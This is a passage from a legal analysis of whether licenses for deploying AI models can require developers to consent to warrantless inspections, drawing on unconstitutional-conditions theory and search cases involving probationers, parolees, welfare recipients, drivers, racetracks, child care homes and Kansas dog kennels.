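Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, tried to rescue the idea by distinguishing threats from offers. A threat leaves a person worse off than the treatment they could otherwise expect (the baseline), and an offer leaves them better off. The robber makes a threat because the victim already owned both the money and the life. Whether a developer's license is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If companies could release models freely until last year, the license takes away an existing freedom and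 returns it only if they consent to inspection, which looks like a threat. If the baseline is a world in which nobody may release a dangerous model, the same license is an offer. The baseline can also shift, since after twenty years of licensing everyone might expect a permit to include a search clause.

According to Levine and colleagues, the legal scholar Mitchell Berman argues that the state acts unconstitutionally when it imposes a burden to discourage or punish the use of a right. This test would forbid an agency from withholding licenses in order to stop developers from asking for warrants, but it would probably allow an agency to withhold them because it could not tell whether a model was safe without looking inside. The agency's purpose is hard to prove, since every agency will say that it wanted information. The drafting may give some evidence. If inspectors could do their job with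 administrative warrants, a clause that eliminates warrants is hard to explain as a means of obtaining information.

In 1989, Kathleen Sullivan argued that courts should look beyond the individual bargain and protect the overall distribution of power between government and citizens. That meant keeping the public and private spheres apart, ensuring that government treats recipients of benefits evenhandedly, and preventing a hierarchy in which only some people can exercise their rights. One developer's consent might matter little, but a standard clause in every license would open the whole industry to entry by officials. Her concern about hierarchy also applies if large companies can avoid the clause by moving their work elsewhere and small ones cannot.

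Her proposed test is less useful here. She would subject conditions that put pressure on certain preferred liberties to the same strict scrutiny as direct burdens on those liberties. That standard is demanding for speech, but a search that government orders directly only has to be reasonable. A court that took her formula literally would therefore return to the reasonableness analysis in *Burger* and *Patel*. The clause in this example would fail, but only because the example assumes that the searches are unreasonable.

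Richard Epstein, a law professor who writes on law and economics, treats the doctrine as a restraint on government's bargaining power. *Unconstitutional Conditions* (Hamburger 2012) summarizes Epstein's 1993 book as arguing that the doctrine addresses the problem of government monopoly. A developer that dislikes a landlord's terms can rent elsewhere, but it can get a deployment license only from the government. On this theory, a court should be suspicious when an agency uses its monopoly to demand more than it needs, such as unlimited searches in return for permission to release one model.

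The theory explains why licenses seem more troubling than ordinary government contracts. It gives less guidance on how much an agency may ask for, because there is no competitive market in permissions for comparison. A demand for inspection also isn't always a sign of monopoly, since an insurer facing plenty of competition might refuse to cover a data center it could not visit. Einer Elhauge, drawing on contract law, instead asks whether a deal leaves both sides better off than they would be without it. But the answer depends on what the government would have done without the deal, which is again the problem of baselines.

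**No general doctrine.** Cass Sunstein concluded in 1990 that the doctrine was an anachronism. On this view, courts should ask what each constitutional provision requires and what reasons would justify the particular interference, rather than apply one theory to all conditions. For the developer, the question is whether these searches are reasonable given the license, the dangers of the model and the limits on inspectors. This approach fits the Supreme Court's practice better than the other theories do, because the Court already uses a different test for almost every right.

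Sunstein's approach is weak in this example because the Fourth Amendment has its own rule about consent. A judge who looks only at search law may find the developer's signature, ask whether the developer understood it, and stop. A general doctrine is useful mainly because it requires the judge to ask whether the government was entitled to demand the signature. A judge following Sunstein's approach can reach the same question, but only by treating the pressure to sign as part of what makes a search unreasonable.

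**Consent cannot enlarge power.** Hamburger thinks the other theories all make the mistake of trying to say when consent excuses an otherwise unconstitutional restriction. In his view it never does, because the Constitution is a law made by the people and its rights are legal limits on government. A private person can choose not to exercise a right, but cannot use a side agreement to give government a power that the people withheld from it. Hamburger had earlier accepted the common distinction between regulatory and contractual conditions, but he abandoned it in this article.

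Hamburger rejects the argument that broadcasters validate restrictions on their programs by agreeing to them in a license application, according to the Cato Institute's *Beware Bureaucrats Bearing Gifts*, a review of his later book on the subject. By that reasoning, the developer's consent clause should fail too. He also argues that government cannot delegate what it may not do itself, so a federal agency could not save the clause by having a private body carry out the searches. That would matter for schemes like the 2025 chip rule, which relied on private assessors, if an assessor's inspection went further than an official's lawfully could.

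The objection from search law is serious because consent often makes a search lawful, as Alcala's did in *Schneckloth*. Hamburger says that "most" of the Constitution's limits do not define government power in terms of consent, so the Fourth Amendment could be an exception. If lack of permission is part of what makes a search unreasonable, the Amendment does not forbid a search the owner agrees to, and the owner's consent gives officials no forbidden power.

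Hamburger's best reply concerns timing. Alcala permitted one search, but a license clause gives officials a continuing power to enter over the licensee's objection. In a passage of his 2021 book that Levine and colleagues quote, Hamburger argues that a condition requiring "a future sacrifice of a right" goes beyond not using the right now, because it lets government prevent the person from using it later. If that is correct, a developer could validly admit an inspector who arrives on Tuesday but could not validly promise in January to admit every inspector that year. The Supreme Court has not adopted this distinction as a general rule, and the Court's acceptance of plea bargains, in which defendants often give up future appeals, counts against it.

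## How have courts treated search conditions on probation, bail, welfare and driving?

If courts accepted Hamburger's objection to promising future access, it would upset many arrangements outside business licensing. States ask offenders, defendants awaiting trial, welfare applicants and motorists to agree to later searches in return for something they want. Courts have upheld many of these terms, usually because they found the searches reasonable, and have treated the signed agreement as only one factor in the government's favor.

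### Probation

A Wisconsin court put Joseph Griffin on probation in September 1980 for resisting arrest and other offenses. Under a state regulation, any probation officer could search a probationer's home without a warrant if a supervisor approved and the officer had "reasonable grounds" to believe contraband was there. Refusing a search violated the terms of probation. In April 1983 a police detective reported that there were or might be guns in Griffin's apartment. Probation officers searched it and found a handgun, and Griffin received a two-year prison sentence.

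In *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on "special needs", an exception for searches that serve a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and that the usual requirements would make impracticable. It did not rely on consent, which would have been difficult because Wisconsin issued the regulation more than a year after Griffin's probation began. Scalia reasoned that if officers needed a warrant, a judge would decide how closely to supervise each probationer, and the delay would make it harder to respond to misconduct and weaken the deterrent effect of a possible search. He added that a probation officer, unlike the police, is supposed to consider the welfare of the probationer, whom Wisconsin's regulations called a "client".

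The U.S. Supreme Court listed "supervision of a regulated industry" alongside probation, schools, government offices and prisons as a setting that may present special needs. An AI regulator could therefore rely on special needs without arguing that developers resemble offenders. But the Court was citing its earlier inspection cases, including *Burger* and *Dewey*, so the regulator would still face the limits those cases place on inspectors.

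A California judge imposed a much broader term on Mark Knights, who was on probation for a drug offense. He had to let any probation or law enforcement officer search his person, home, vehicle and belongings at any time, "with or without a search warrant, warrant of arrest or reasonable cause". Knights signed a statement that he had read and understood the terms and agreed to abide by them.

Three days later, someone set fire to a power transformer and a telecommunications vault near Napa County Airport, causing about $1.5 million in damage. Investigators had long suspected Knights and a friend of a string of attacks on the power company, which had cut off Knights's electricity for an unpaid bill. A detective watching Knights's apartment saw the friend leave with what he took to be pipe bombs, and later saw explosive materials in the friend's truck. Relying on the probation order, he searched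 the apartment without a warrant and found a detonation cord and a padlock stamped with the power company's initials.

Two lower courts excluded the evidence because the detective was investigating a crime rather than supervising a probationer. The federal government appealed, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Knights's agreement was valid consent to the search. In *United States v. Knights* (2001), the Court unanimously upheld the search but declined to answer that question, saying it need not decide whether accepting the condition was "a complete waiver of his Fourth Amendment rights" in the sense of *Schneckloth*, the roadside consent case.

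Instead, the justices weighed the intrusion on Knights's privacy against the state's need to search. His conviction had already reduced his liberty, and he had been told unambiguously about the search term in his probation order, which "significantly diminished" the privacy he could reasonably expect. The state, for its part, had good reason to think that a probationer was more likely than other people to break the law. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the detective needed only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause that still requires some specific ground for suspecting the person searched. The order's terms allowed searches without any suspicion, but the justices expressly left open whether such a search would be lawful.

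### Parole

The Court took up that question five years later in a case about parole, which is release from prison before the end of a sentence. California law required every prisoner eligible for parole to agree in writing to searches by any parole or peace officer at any hour, "with or without a search warrant and with or without cause". Donald Samson had signed such an agreement. In September 2002, a police officer in San Bruno stopped him because he believed there was a warrant for Samson's arrest. The officer learned by radio that there was none, but searched him anyway because he was on parole. The officer found methamphetamine in a cigarette box, and Samson was sentenced to seven years in prison.

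In *Samson v. California* (2006), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a suspicionless search of a parolee. They regarded parole as closer to imprisonment than probation is. A California parolee stayed in the legal custody of the corrections department, took mandatory drug tests, and needed permission to travel more than 50 miles from home. The majority also stressed the difficulty of supervising more than 130,000 parolees, of whom 68 to 70 percent reoffended or returned to prison. It reasoned that requiring suspicion would give parolees more opportunity to anticipate searches and hide evidence. The recidivism figure is less alarming than it looks, because according to the state's own breakdown 55 percent of parolees went back to prison for parole violations and only 13 percent for new felonies.

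The U.S. Supreme Court majority again declined to rely on consent. California's appeals court had held that a prisoner who refused the search term would stay in prison until he agreed or had served the rest of his sentence. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, called the state's consent argument "sophistry" because officials could search the prisoner whether he stayed in prison or left.

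Stevens also thought the majority's reliance on notice was circular. A state cannot show that a parolee has no legitimate expectation of privacy by pointing to the rule he is challenging. Using an example from an earlier case, Stevens argued that if the government announced on national television that it would enter every home without a warrant, everyone would have notice, but their constitutional rights would not shrink. The objection is a good one, but it does not affect the majority's other ground, that parole is a continuation of a criminal sentence.

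In both cases the signature proved that the offender knew he could be searched. A notice clause could prove the same thing, so neither *Knights* nor *Samson* is a reason for an agency to prefer a consent clause. An agency that copied California's wording into a deployment license could show that the developer knew what to expect, but it would still need something other than a criminal conviction to justify the search.

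The federal government assumed in *Knights* that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine limited what a probationer could validly agree to, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. It argued that the search condition satisfied the doctrine because the condition directly helped the state run its probation system. The justices never ruled on this argument, but an AI regulator could make much the same one about inspection and licensing.

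### A defendant awaiting trial

The importance of the conviction became clear when a federal appeals court considered similar wording signed by a man awaiting trial. Nevada police had arrested Raymond Scott on drug charges. To be released, he had to sign a form agreeing to random drug tests "anytime of the day or night by any peace officer without a warrant" and to searches of his home for drugs. The government conceded that a judge had checked off these conditions on a standard list.

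Officers tested Scott's urine at his house because of an informant's tip that fell short of probable cause. The result was positive for methamphetamine, though a more accurate test later came back negative. The officers arrested him, searched the house and found a shotgun. A federal grand jury charged him with possessing an unregistered shotgun.

In *United States v. Scott* (2006), a divided Ninth Circuit panel excluded the gun found in a search that Scott had agreed to as a condition of pretrial release. Judge Alex Kozinski acknowledged that the offer seemed to make Scott better off, because it gave him an alternative to jail. But he applied the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, reasoning that even if a state can hold a defendant, it cannot release him on condition that he chop off a finger. Scott's consent was therefore valid only if the search was reasonable, and the consent was one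 of the circumstances to consider in judging reasonableness.

Kozinski worried about how such bargains would affect everyone's privacy. Whether an intrusion counts as a search depends partly on how much privacy the person expected, and someone who signs a search term expects less. If the signature alone decided the question, the intrusion would not count as a search and the Fourth Amendment would not apply. Routine use of such terms could then contribute to what the Ninth Circuit called a "downward ratchet of privacy expectations".

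The same thing could happen in AI licensing. Suppose every large developer signed a standard clause allowing unannounced inspection. An agency could later cite those signatures against a developer that had never signed, as evidence that nobody in the industry expects privacy. That developer could respond, citing *Scott*, that government should not be able to reduce a constitutional right by first making its surrender routine.

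After deciding that consent was not enough, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the drug test was reasonable on other grounds. The government said testing protected the community and helped ensure that defendants came to court. The first purpose was ordinary crime prevention, which cannot be a special need. The second was legitimate, but Nevada had produced no evidence that drug use made defendants miss their court dates. *Knights* did not justify the test either, because a defendant awaiting trial is presumed innocent and a criminal charge alone does not show that he is more dangerous than anyone else.

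Under the ruling, drug testing might still be allowed if a legislature found that drug use leads to missed hearings, or if a judge found this about a particular defendant. The court also thought the balance would usually be different if defendants reported for testing somewhere other than their homes.

Judge Jay Bybee dissented because he thought the state court had been more careful than the majority acknowledged. The state court had checked only eight of the twelve conditions on the form and had added by hand that officers could search only for drugs and alcohol. When the full court declined to rehear *United States v. Raymond Lee Scott*, Judge Callahan and six colleagues dissented, arguing that the decision would burden pretrial release throughout the circuit's nine states. Those states include California, so *Scott* would be an important precedent for many AI companies. It does not bind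 courts elsewhere, and the Supreme Court decided *Samson* ten days after the Ninth Circuit issued the final version of its opinion.

### Welfare

The government's strongest precedent on benefits is an older case about home visits. New York required caseworkers to visit families who received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program. In May 1969 a caseworker wrote to Barbara James, the mother of a two-year-old, that she would visit the following week. James offered to supply relevant information but refused to do so at home. The city stopped her benefits.

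In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision on two grounds. The majority said that no search was involved, because James committed no crime by refusing and nobody would enter without her permission. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the choice was "entirely hers" and compared her to a taxpayer who declines to prove a deduction and so loses it.

The majority then held that even if the visit was a search, it was reasonable. The visit was meant to check on a child's welfare and the use of public money. James had received written notice several days ahead, and the rules forbade forced entry, visits outside working hours and snooping. The visitor was a caseworker rather than a police officer. Justice Byron White accepted this second ground but did not join the part of the opinion that found no search.

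The first ground would justify almost any inspection condition if refusal led only to the loss of a benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court did not go that far, warning that early-morning mass raids on welfare recipients' homes would present a different case. That warning would make little sense if the freedom to decline benefits always settled the matter. The first ground is also hard to reconcile with *Perry* and *Turley*, the teacher's and architects' cases that the Court decided over the next two years. In both, it treated the loss of a public contract as a penalty, although neither case was about a search.

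*Wyman* supports BIS's position more than Kansas's. A foreign data center that refused to sign the VEU statement lost access to a faster procedure, much as James lost her payments, but a Kansas kennel owner who turned an inspector away committed a crime. The *Wyman* majority distinguished *Camara* and *See* on that ground, since the occupants in those cases had faced prosecution for refusing entry.

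Justice William O. Douglas dissented, asking whether government could use its spending to "buy up" constitutional rights. He doubted that the Court would have accepted the same demand on a rich farmer whom the government paid not to grow crops. He wrote that *See* contained "not the slightest hint" that government could make a business license depend on consent to the searches that the ruling had forbidden. He thought it strange to protect a businessman at work while refusing the same protection to a mother at home. His dissent is not binding, and the majority did not respond to his point about licenses.

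Florida relied on consent for a more intrusive search in 2011, when it began requiring a urine test from everyone who applied for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a later federal welfare program. Luis Lebron, who was raising a five-year-old son and caring for his disabled mother, signed the form agreeing to a test, then changed his mind. The state denied his application, although it found him eligible in every other respect. He could have received at most $241 a month for a family of two.

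In 2014, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the testing law in *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families*. Both sides accepted that a urine test was a search, so Florida had to show a special need for testing people it did not suspect of drug use. The court contrasted welfare applicants with railroad workers involved in accidents and customs officers who carried guns or intercepted drugs. The Supreme Court had allowed testing of those workers because a mistake by one of them could kill people or compromise drug enforcement. It had also allowed testing of some public-school students, for whom the state acts as a guardian.

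Florida's own figures did not support its case. While the law was in force, 4,046 applicants took the test and 108 of them (2.67 percent) tested positive. Another 2,306 otherwise eligible people did not complete the process. Some of them may have been drug users deterred by the test, but the figures cannot show how many. The only admissible study of the group, which the state did in 1998, found less drug use among applicants than current estimates showed for Florida's population as a whole.

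As a fallback, the state argued that applicants had agreed to the test. The Eleventh Circuit answered that when a benefit depends on testing without suspicion, voluntariness is treated as "a factor baked into the special needs reasonableness analysis ...". Earlier in the case, the same court had rejected the consent argument under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, quoting *Perry*. An AI licensing agency that followed *Lebron* would have to justify its inspections before the developer's signed consent could help it much.

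Barbara James and Luis Lebron both risked losing only their benefits, so the penalty for refusing does not explain why she lost and he won. But New York proposed an announced visit during working hours to confirm facts that affected eligibility, while Florida wanted a sample of bodily fluid to look for a problem that it could not show was common.

### Driving

All fifty states have implied consent laws, which treat anyone who drives on public roads as having agreed to a breath or blood test if arrested for drunk driving. A driver who refuses can lose his license, and prosecutors may be able to use the refusal as evidence of guilt. Some states have also made refusal a crime. Kansas's kennel statute similarly treats acceptance of a license as consent.

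As Levine and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court held in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) that police may require a breath test after an arrest without a warrant, but it found blood tests much more intrusive. A state could not threaten criminal punishment to compel a blood test unless police had a warrant or faced an emergency. The Court left in place civil penalties, such as losing a driver's license, and the use of a refusal as evidence. But it said there must be a limit to the consequences that motorists can be deemed to have consented to simply by driving.

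By analogy, a clause that lets an agency suspend a deployment license when a developer refuses inspection would be easier to defend than one that makes the refusal a crime. But the analogy gives the agency only limited support, because a routine inspection requires no suspicion and could expose a developer's whole business. Police test a driver after arresting him on suspicion of a particular offense, and a breath test measures only alcohol.

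Three years after *Birchfield*, Wisconsin asked the Supreme Court to treat implied consent as real consent in a case where police had taken blood from an unconscious driver. The state argued in the alternative that it could make a blood test a reasonable condition of driving, citing the Court's rulings on closely regulated industries. If the Court had agreed, AI regulators would have had a precedent directly linking license conditions to warrantless inspections. The Court instead ruled for the state on a ground neither side had proposed, the urgency of testing before alcohol leaves the blood.

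### Was the Supreme Court right to avoid the doctrine?

Levine and colleagues argue that this avoidance is a pattern. In *Birchfield*, the drivers' lawyers had argued that the state was using its control of licenses to extract a waiver of constitutional rights, and North Dakota's highest court had considered the doctrine. The justices still analyzed the tests as searches following an arrest. They have treated drug testing, home searches of probationers, and inspections of regulated businesses similarly. They ask how far the Fourth Amendment extends and whether officials complied with it, but they don't examine whether the government's exchange of a benefit for a waiver of rights was fair.

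Levine and colleagues write that the government almost always wins under this approach and that exceptions to the warrant rule have multiplied. They concede that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine would not change every result, because some search conditions are relevant to the benefit and proportionate to the government's interest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson remarked in 2022 that the Court apparently does not ask about unconstitutional conditions when criminal defendants trade away their rights for lighter sentences. She was speaking during argument over whether a state could make companies accept lawsuits in its courts as a condition of doing business there.

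Scholars have also looked for ways to avoid asking whether a person was pressured into consenting. *Illegitimate Choices* (Slobogin and Weisburd, 2024) points out that courts often call a decision voluntary in circumstances most people would find coercive. For example, the Supreme Court once upheld a prosecutor's threat to bring a charge carrying a possible life sentence unless the defendant pleaded guilty and accepted five years. Given such precedents, a person who argues that he had no real choice will usually lose.

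Under one proposed test, judges would ask whether the government was entitled to offer the choice. Even a voluntary agreement would not justify a search in three situations. The first is when Supreme Court decisions have made consent irrelevant, as when a public hospital tested pregnant women for cocaine and gave the results to the police. The second is when the government attaches a condition that is not narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The third is when the benefit itself is illegitimate, as when a person agrees to a search only to avoid police harassment.

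The middle category would matter most to an AI developer. A government could plausibly claim a compelling interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of a model. It would have more trouble showing that a clause waiving all warrants was narrowly tailored if inspectors could work with administrative warrants. But Slobogin and Weisburd designed the test for criminal cases, and, like Sullivan's strict scrutiny, it is more demanding than the Fourth Amendment's own standard. A court using it might strike down an inspection that a developer had agreed to but uphold the same inspection if Congress had required it directly.

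The Supreme Court's practice has a better defense than its opinions usually give. As Kansas argued about its kennel inspections, a person who agrees to a search that would be reasonable anyway gives up no right. If the search would be unreasonable, *Scott* and *Lebron* show that a judge can reject it despite signed consent. A reasonableness inquiry already weighs the government's need and the extent of the intrusion, so a separate unconstitutional conditions doctrine would mostly repeat that analysis. The government can also lose without the separate doctrine, as *Birchfield* shows.

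The Court's choice not to decide the consent question also protected Knights in one respect. If the justices had treated his signature as a complete waiver, the probation order would have let police search his home without any suspicion. A practical argument for allowing some search conditions is that a judge who cannot impose one may decide to keep the person in custody.

This defense depends on judges giving the disputed term little weight when they assess privacy. In *Samson*, the majority treated the search condition as one reason the parolee expected little privacy, then used that low expectation to uphold the condition. Even in *Scott*, the court accepted that Scott's signature somewhat reduced his expectation of privacy, though not enough to justify the search. If a court gave a license clause more weight than that, the agency could partly justify its own searches by adding the clause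 to its application form, and the unconstitutional conditions doctrine would no longer be redundant.

### What a licensed company has in common with these people

Unlike Knights and Samson, a licensed company has not been sentenced for anything. It is closer to Scott, whom the state could not presume to be dangerous. A regulator would do better to rely on the hazards of the work, as the Supreme Court did when it allowed drug tests of railroad staff after accidents. Those workers had no convictions, but an impaired one could cause a disaster before a supervisor noticed anything wrong. An agency could make a similar argument about a developer whose model might help someone attack a power grid. *Lebron* suggests that the agency should support this argument with evidence, though the Supreme Court upheld drug testing of customs officers without proof of a drug problem among them.

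Supervision is the feature a company shares most fully. A license creates a continuing relationship with an agency, and *Griffin* expressly mentions regulated industries. But an AI inspector has no duty to look after the developer's welfare, as Griffin's probation officer did for him. The agency would also need to keep its inspections separate from criminal investigation. The Supreme Court rejected the hospital's drug tests largely because the police were closely involved. Stevens similarly objected that the search in *Samson* served ordinary law enforcement, since possessing a small amount of drugs was not even grounds for revoking parole. *Knights* allowed a search for investigative purposes, but the detective had reasonable suspicion. According to the Department of Justice, Knights's form of probation did not involve direct supervision by a probation officer, so supervision cannot have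 been the main reason he lost.

The company shares the third feature, a limited search, only if the agency drafts the clause that way. Wisconsin required a supervisor's approval and reasonable grounds. New York gave written notice and kept its visits to working hours. An AI agency could adopt any of these limits, and its inspections would also intrude less because they would cover offices and data centers rather than homes, where privacy is strongest. California's parole term banned arbitrary or harassing searches but set almost no other limits. It is a poor model for a deployment license because the Court upheld it for people who were still in the legal custody of the prison system.

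## When may a business or occupational license require consent to inspection?

The closest precedents for an AI license are cases about people who needed permission to run a business or keep a job, rather than people serving sentences or claiming benefits. These cases involve horse racing, child care, rental housing, dog training and massage. Courts have usually upheld an inspection condition if officials could lawfully have made the same search without it, and rejected it otherwise. Two rulings from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, are exceptions.

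### A racetrack and its dormitories

New York's racing board licenses the owners, trainers, drivers and grooms who work in harness racing. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2d Cir. 2002), each licensee had signed an application containing the words "I waive my rights to object to any search". The waiver covered searches of the licensee's body, personal belongings and any premises the licensee occupied on racetrack grounds.

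On December 9, 1997, an investigator named Joel Leveson and 23 other board employees searched Yonkers Raceway without a warrant, from shortly before 7 a.m. until about 8 p.m. One of them, an off-duty police officer, handled a drug-sniffing dog. In the barns they looked for needles, syringes and injection bottles, which people could use to drug horses. They also searched about 100 dormitory rooms, where Leveson had instructed them to look for cocaine, guns and people staying without permission. They found a needle and syringes in the room of Michael Forte, a trainer and driver, and what they believed was marijuana in the room of Wardell Washington, a groom.

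The trial judge treated the signed applications as equivalent to consent. The Second Circuit instead upheld the searches of the barns and vehicles because the board's rules had warned people that it might search those areas for horse drugs, and officials do not need consent for a search that is already constitutional. George Fulfree, one of the men investigators patted down, had no license, and his claim failed along with those of the licensees.

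Forte and Washington won because they used their rooms as homes. Forte had paid a deposit and had a key, and Washington slept in his room about four nights a week. The court accepted that the warning in the license application somewhat reduced their expectation of privacy, but not enough to justify the search. It also thought the board could protect the integrity of racing by searching the barns, the vehicles and the people near the horses. After finding the dormitory search unreasonable, the court refused to treat the men's signatures as consent to it. It called the blanket waiver an unreasonable demand and saw no evidence that the men knew they could refuse, or that they could have refused and still worked in racing.

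The signatures therefore did not determine whether the searches at Yonkers were lawful. The barn searches were lawful even against Fulfree, who held no license, and the dormitory searches were unlawful even against two men who had signed.

The 2002 decision is narrow because it covers only the two dormitory rooms whose occupants had testified about how they used them. An earlier version of the opinion, the Second Circuit's *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2001), had treated the raceway's dormitories in general as homes. A data center is not a home, so its operator could not claim the same degree of privacy. The operator could still use the court's reasoning about the waiver, but would first have to show that the search was unreasonable on other grounds.

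### Agreeing to what officials may already do

Saginaw, Michigan, requires owners of vacant buildings to register them. The registration form gave the city permission to enter and secure a building if it became "dangerous" under the city's ordinance or other housing laws. Several owners refused to register, and the city fined a family trust that owned some of the buildings. In *Benjamin v. Stemple* (2019), the Sixth Circuit upheld the form because it did not require the owners to give up any right they had.

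Under the ordinance, an inspector's opinion that a building is dangerous only starts the process. The owner then receives notice of a hearing before an officer who is not a city employee, and may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the inspector. An owner who loses can go to an appeals board and then to court. The judges read the form as allowing entry only after the hearing officer had found the building dangerous. Owners therefore had a chance to object before entry, as *Patel*, the hotel register case, requires. The court thought this process protected owners far better than a warrant application, at which a judge hears only the government's side.

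The owners argued that if this reading was correct, the form added nothing to the ordinance. The court agreed but saw nothing strange about that, because a city might reasonably remind people of their legal duties and ask them to accept those duties in advance, hoping to avoid lawsuits. It also said it would interpret an ambiguous form to avoid unconstitutional entries.

Reading a consent clause that way saves it from being struck down but also limits what officials can do with it. A Saginaw inspector who entered before the hearing could not rely on the owner's signature. An AI developer might benefit similarly if a court read a vaguely worded license as permitting only reasonable inspections. A court would have more trouble reading that limit into a clause that expressly waived warrants and advance notice.

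### A child care home

Angie Hall ran a licensed child care business on the lower level of her house in Middleville, Michigan. When she renewed her license in 2008, she checked a box giving the state permission to make "a necessary and reasonable investigation" and to inspect her "facility and services".

Two years later, someone complained anonymously that Hall was caring for too many children and hiding some of them from inspectors. A state official, Katrice Sweet, entered without knocking and searched the house, including the family's bedrooms, closets and cabinets. She found four children behind a locked door on the lower level, in a workout room that the state had not approved for child care. These four brought the total to fifteen, three more than the license allowed. In 2011, after a complaint that Hall was working without an assistant, Sweet and her supervisor searched the entire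 house again and found no violations.

Hall and her husband sued. They conceded that the form allowed inspection of the approved child care space, but said it did not cover their private rooms. In *Angie Hall v. Katrice Sweet* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that the consent covered the whole house. Michigan law defined a group child care home as a private residence, so the court concluded that the "facility" was the residence. The consent was meant to let officials check compliance with the child care rules, and a search for hidden children could extend anywhere a child might be. The Halls had not tried to withdraw or limit the consent during either search.

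The court also held that the state could require this consent for the license. It considered the condition reasonable because the state had a very strong interest in children's safety and people who choose to run a regulated business at home expect less privacy there. It distinguished the Yonkers dormitories, which had no connection to the licensed work.

A separate opinion in *Angie Hall v. Katrice Sweet* called such a broad reading of the consent objectively unreasonable. It pointed out that the complaint behind the first search accused Hall of hiding children, while the complaint behind the second was about a missing assistant. The officials saw an assistant when they arrived for the second search, yet they searched the family's rooms anyway. The objection is strong because, if the purpose of an inspection defines its scope, the inspection should end when officials have achieved that purpose.

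*Hall* is more useful to a licensing agency than the Saginaw case because the officials in *Hall* needed consent to justify their searches. The trial judge had found that Michigan's inspection rules did not authorize the searches and that child care homes did not fall within the exception for closely regulated industries. But *Hall* is unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent. It also shows how much can depend on one undefined word, so a developer that agrees to inspection of its "facility" would want the license to specify whether that includes research unrelated to the licensed model.

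### Dog kennels in Kansas

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at Covey Find Kennel, next to the home he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt, in Winfield, Kansas. He has held a state license since 1999. Kansas requires one for anyone, except a veterinarian, who is paid to board or train four or more dogs or cats in a week. Every year, operators must renew the license and, with it, their "conclusive" consent to inspection.

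State inspectors visited kennels every three months to two years, depending on each kennel's past inspection results. They could enter any part of the property that the business used, which could include the operator's home, kitchen and pantry. The law had forbidden advance notice since 2018. If neither the operator nor a representative was available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, the operator owed a $200 fee.

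The couple sued in 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dismissed the case in 2023. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit revived their search and license claims but rejected their argument that the 30-minute rule violated their right to travel. The district court held a trial in May 2025 and ruled for the couple on June 11.

Kansas defended the searches under the exception for closely regulated industries, so the courts first had to define the industry. The state argued that all the businesses covered by its pet animal law were essentially alike. The Tenth Circuit considered only boarding and training kennels, because their customers own the dogs and will take them elsewhere if an operator mistreats them. Animals at a breeder or pet shop have no outside owner to look after them.

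The appeals court also ruled that Kansas could not use the inspection provision the couple was challenging as evidence that kennels were closely regulated. Justice Stevens had criticized this kind of circular argument in his *Samson* dissent.

The trial court considered four factors in deciding whether the business was closely regulated. Three favored the couple. The fourth favored Kansas because the state had detailed rules on housing, cleaning, feeding and veterinary care that applied to a narrow group of businesses.

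Kansas had inspected boarding kennels without warrants for 34 years, which the court considered short compared with the 140 years of junk shop inspections mentioned in *Burger*. The state replied that kennels were a growing industry because more people now treat their pets like children. The court asked instead whether the industry had been new in 1991, when regulation began, and found no evidence that it had been.

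Other states' practices also suggested that kennel owners would not expect such searches. The Tenth Circuit had surveyed all fifty states and found that 34 regulated pet businesses. Of those, 20 regulated boarding or training kennels, and only nine allowed routine inspections of those kennels without notice or a warrant. In *Burger*, by contrast, 38 states had laws similar to New York's. Colorado and Iowa also license boarding kennels, but their inspectors must get the owner's consent or an administrative warrant instead of relying on the license.

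On the last factor, danger to the public, Kansas conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous but argued that neglect and disease could still harm animals and people. However, the inspectors did not diagnose or test for disease, and left outbreaks to the kennels' own veterinarians and the state health department. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas thought that if risks this general were enough, almost any business could count as closely regulated.

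The court added that the inspections would be unlawful even if the kennels were part of a closely regulated industry. Kansas met one of the *Burger* criteria, because its rules limited when and where inspectors could search. But it had not shown a substantial interest in policing these kennels through warrantless searches. Both the attorney general's office and the state livestock commissioner had opposed regulating boarding kennels, saying there was no demonstrated need.

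Kansas also had not shown that it needed to search without warrants. The state said operators would hide violations if they had time, but the law already gave them 30 minutes before charging the fee. An operator could replace a chewed bowl in that time but could not cure a dog's sores or repair a leaking roof. The parties agreed that obtaining a search warrant in Kansas can take 15 minutes or less. Kansas had authorized administrative warrants for kennels in 2012 but had never used one for a routine inspection.

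Kansas explained that it had never needed a warrant because no kennel operator had refused a routine inspection since 2018. But refusal was a crime, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence that operators were willing. If they were willing, a warrant requirement would have burdened the state very little.

The court addressed the consent clause in two short paragraphs. It held that because the inspections violated the Fourth Amendment, Kansas could not require operators to consent to them each year to renew their licenses. The court did not separately consider how much pressure the operators were under or whether the condition was proportionate.

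The parties agreed on the wording of the injunction, which is narrower than one might expect from the court's reasoning. It bars Kansas from conducting surprise routine inspections of boarding and training kennels or penalizing operators for refusing them. Kansas may still inspect a kennel before issuing its first license, a practice the couple had not challenged. It may also inspect after a complaint or change of ownership, or when an operator renews late, and it may continue surprise inspections of breeders, pet shops and animal shelters.

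Hamburger, whose theory would invalidate nearly all such clauses, founded the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which filed a brief supporting the couple in their appeal. In the group's *In NCLA Amicus Win, District Court Topples Kansas Dog Kennel No-Warrant Inspection* (2025), one of its lawyers said the ruling prevents Kansas's legislature from "using licensing requirements to override important constitutional protections". The ruling does that for these kennels, but the court did not adopt Hamburger's broader theory. A state with evidence of serious danger and a real need for surprise could defend a similar clause.

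### Massage businesses in Montana

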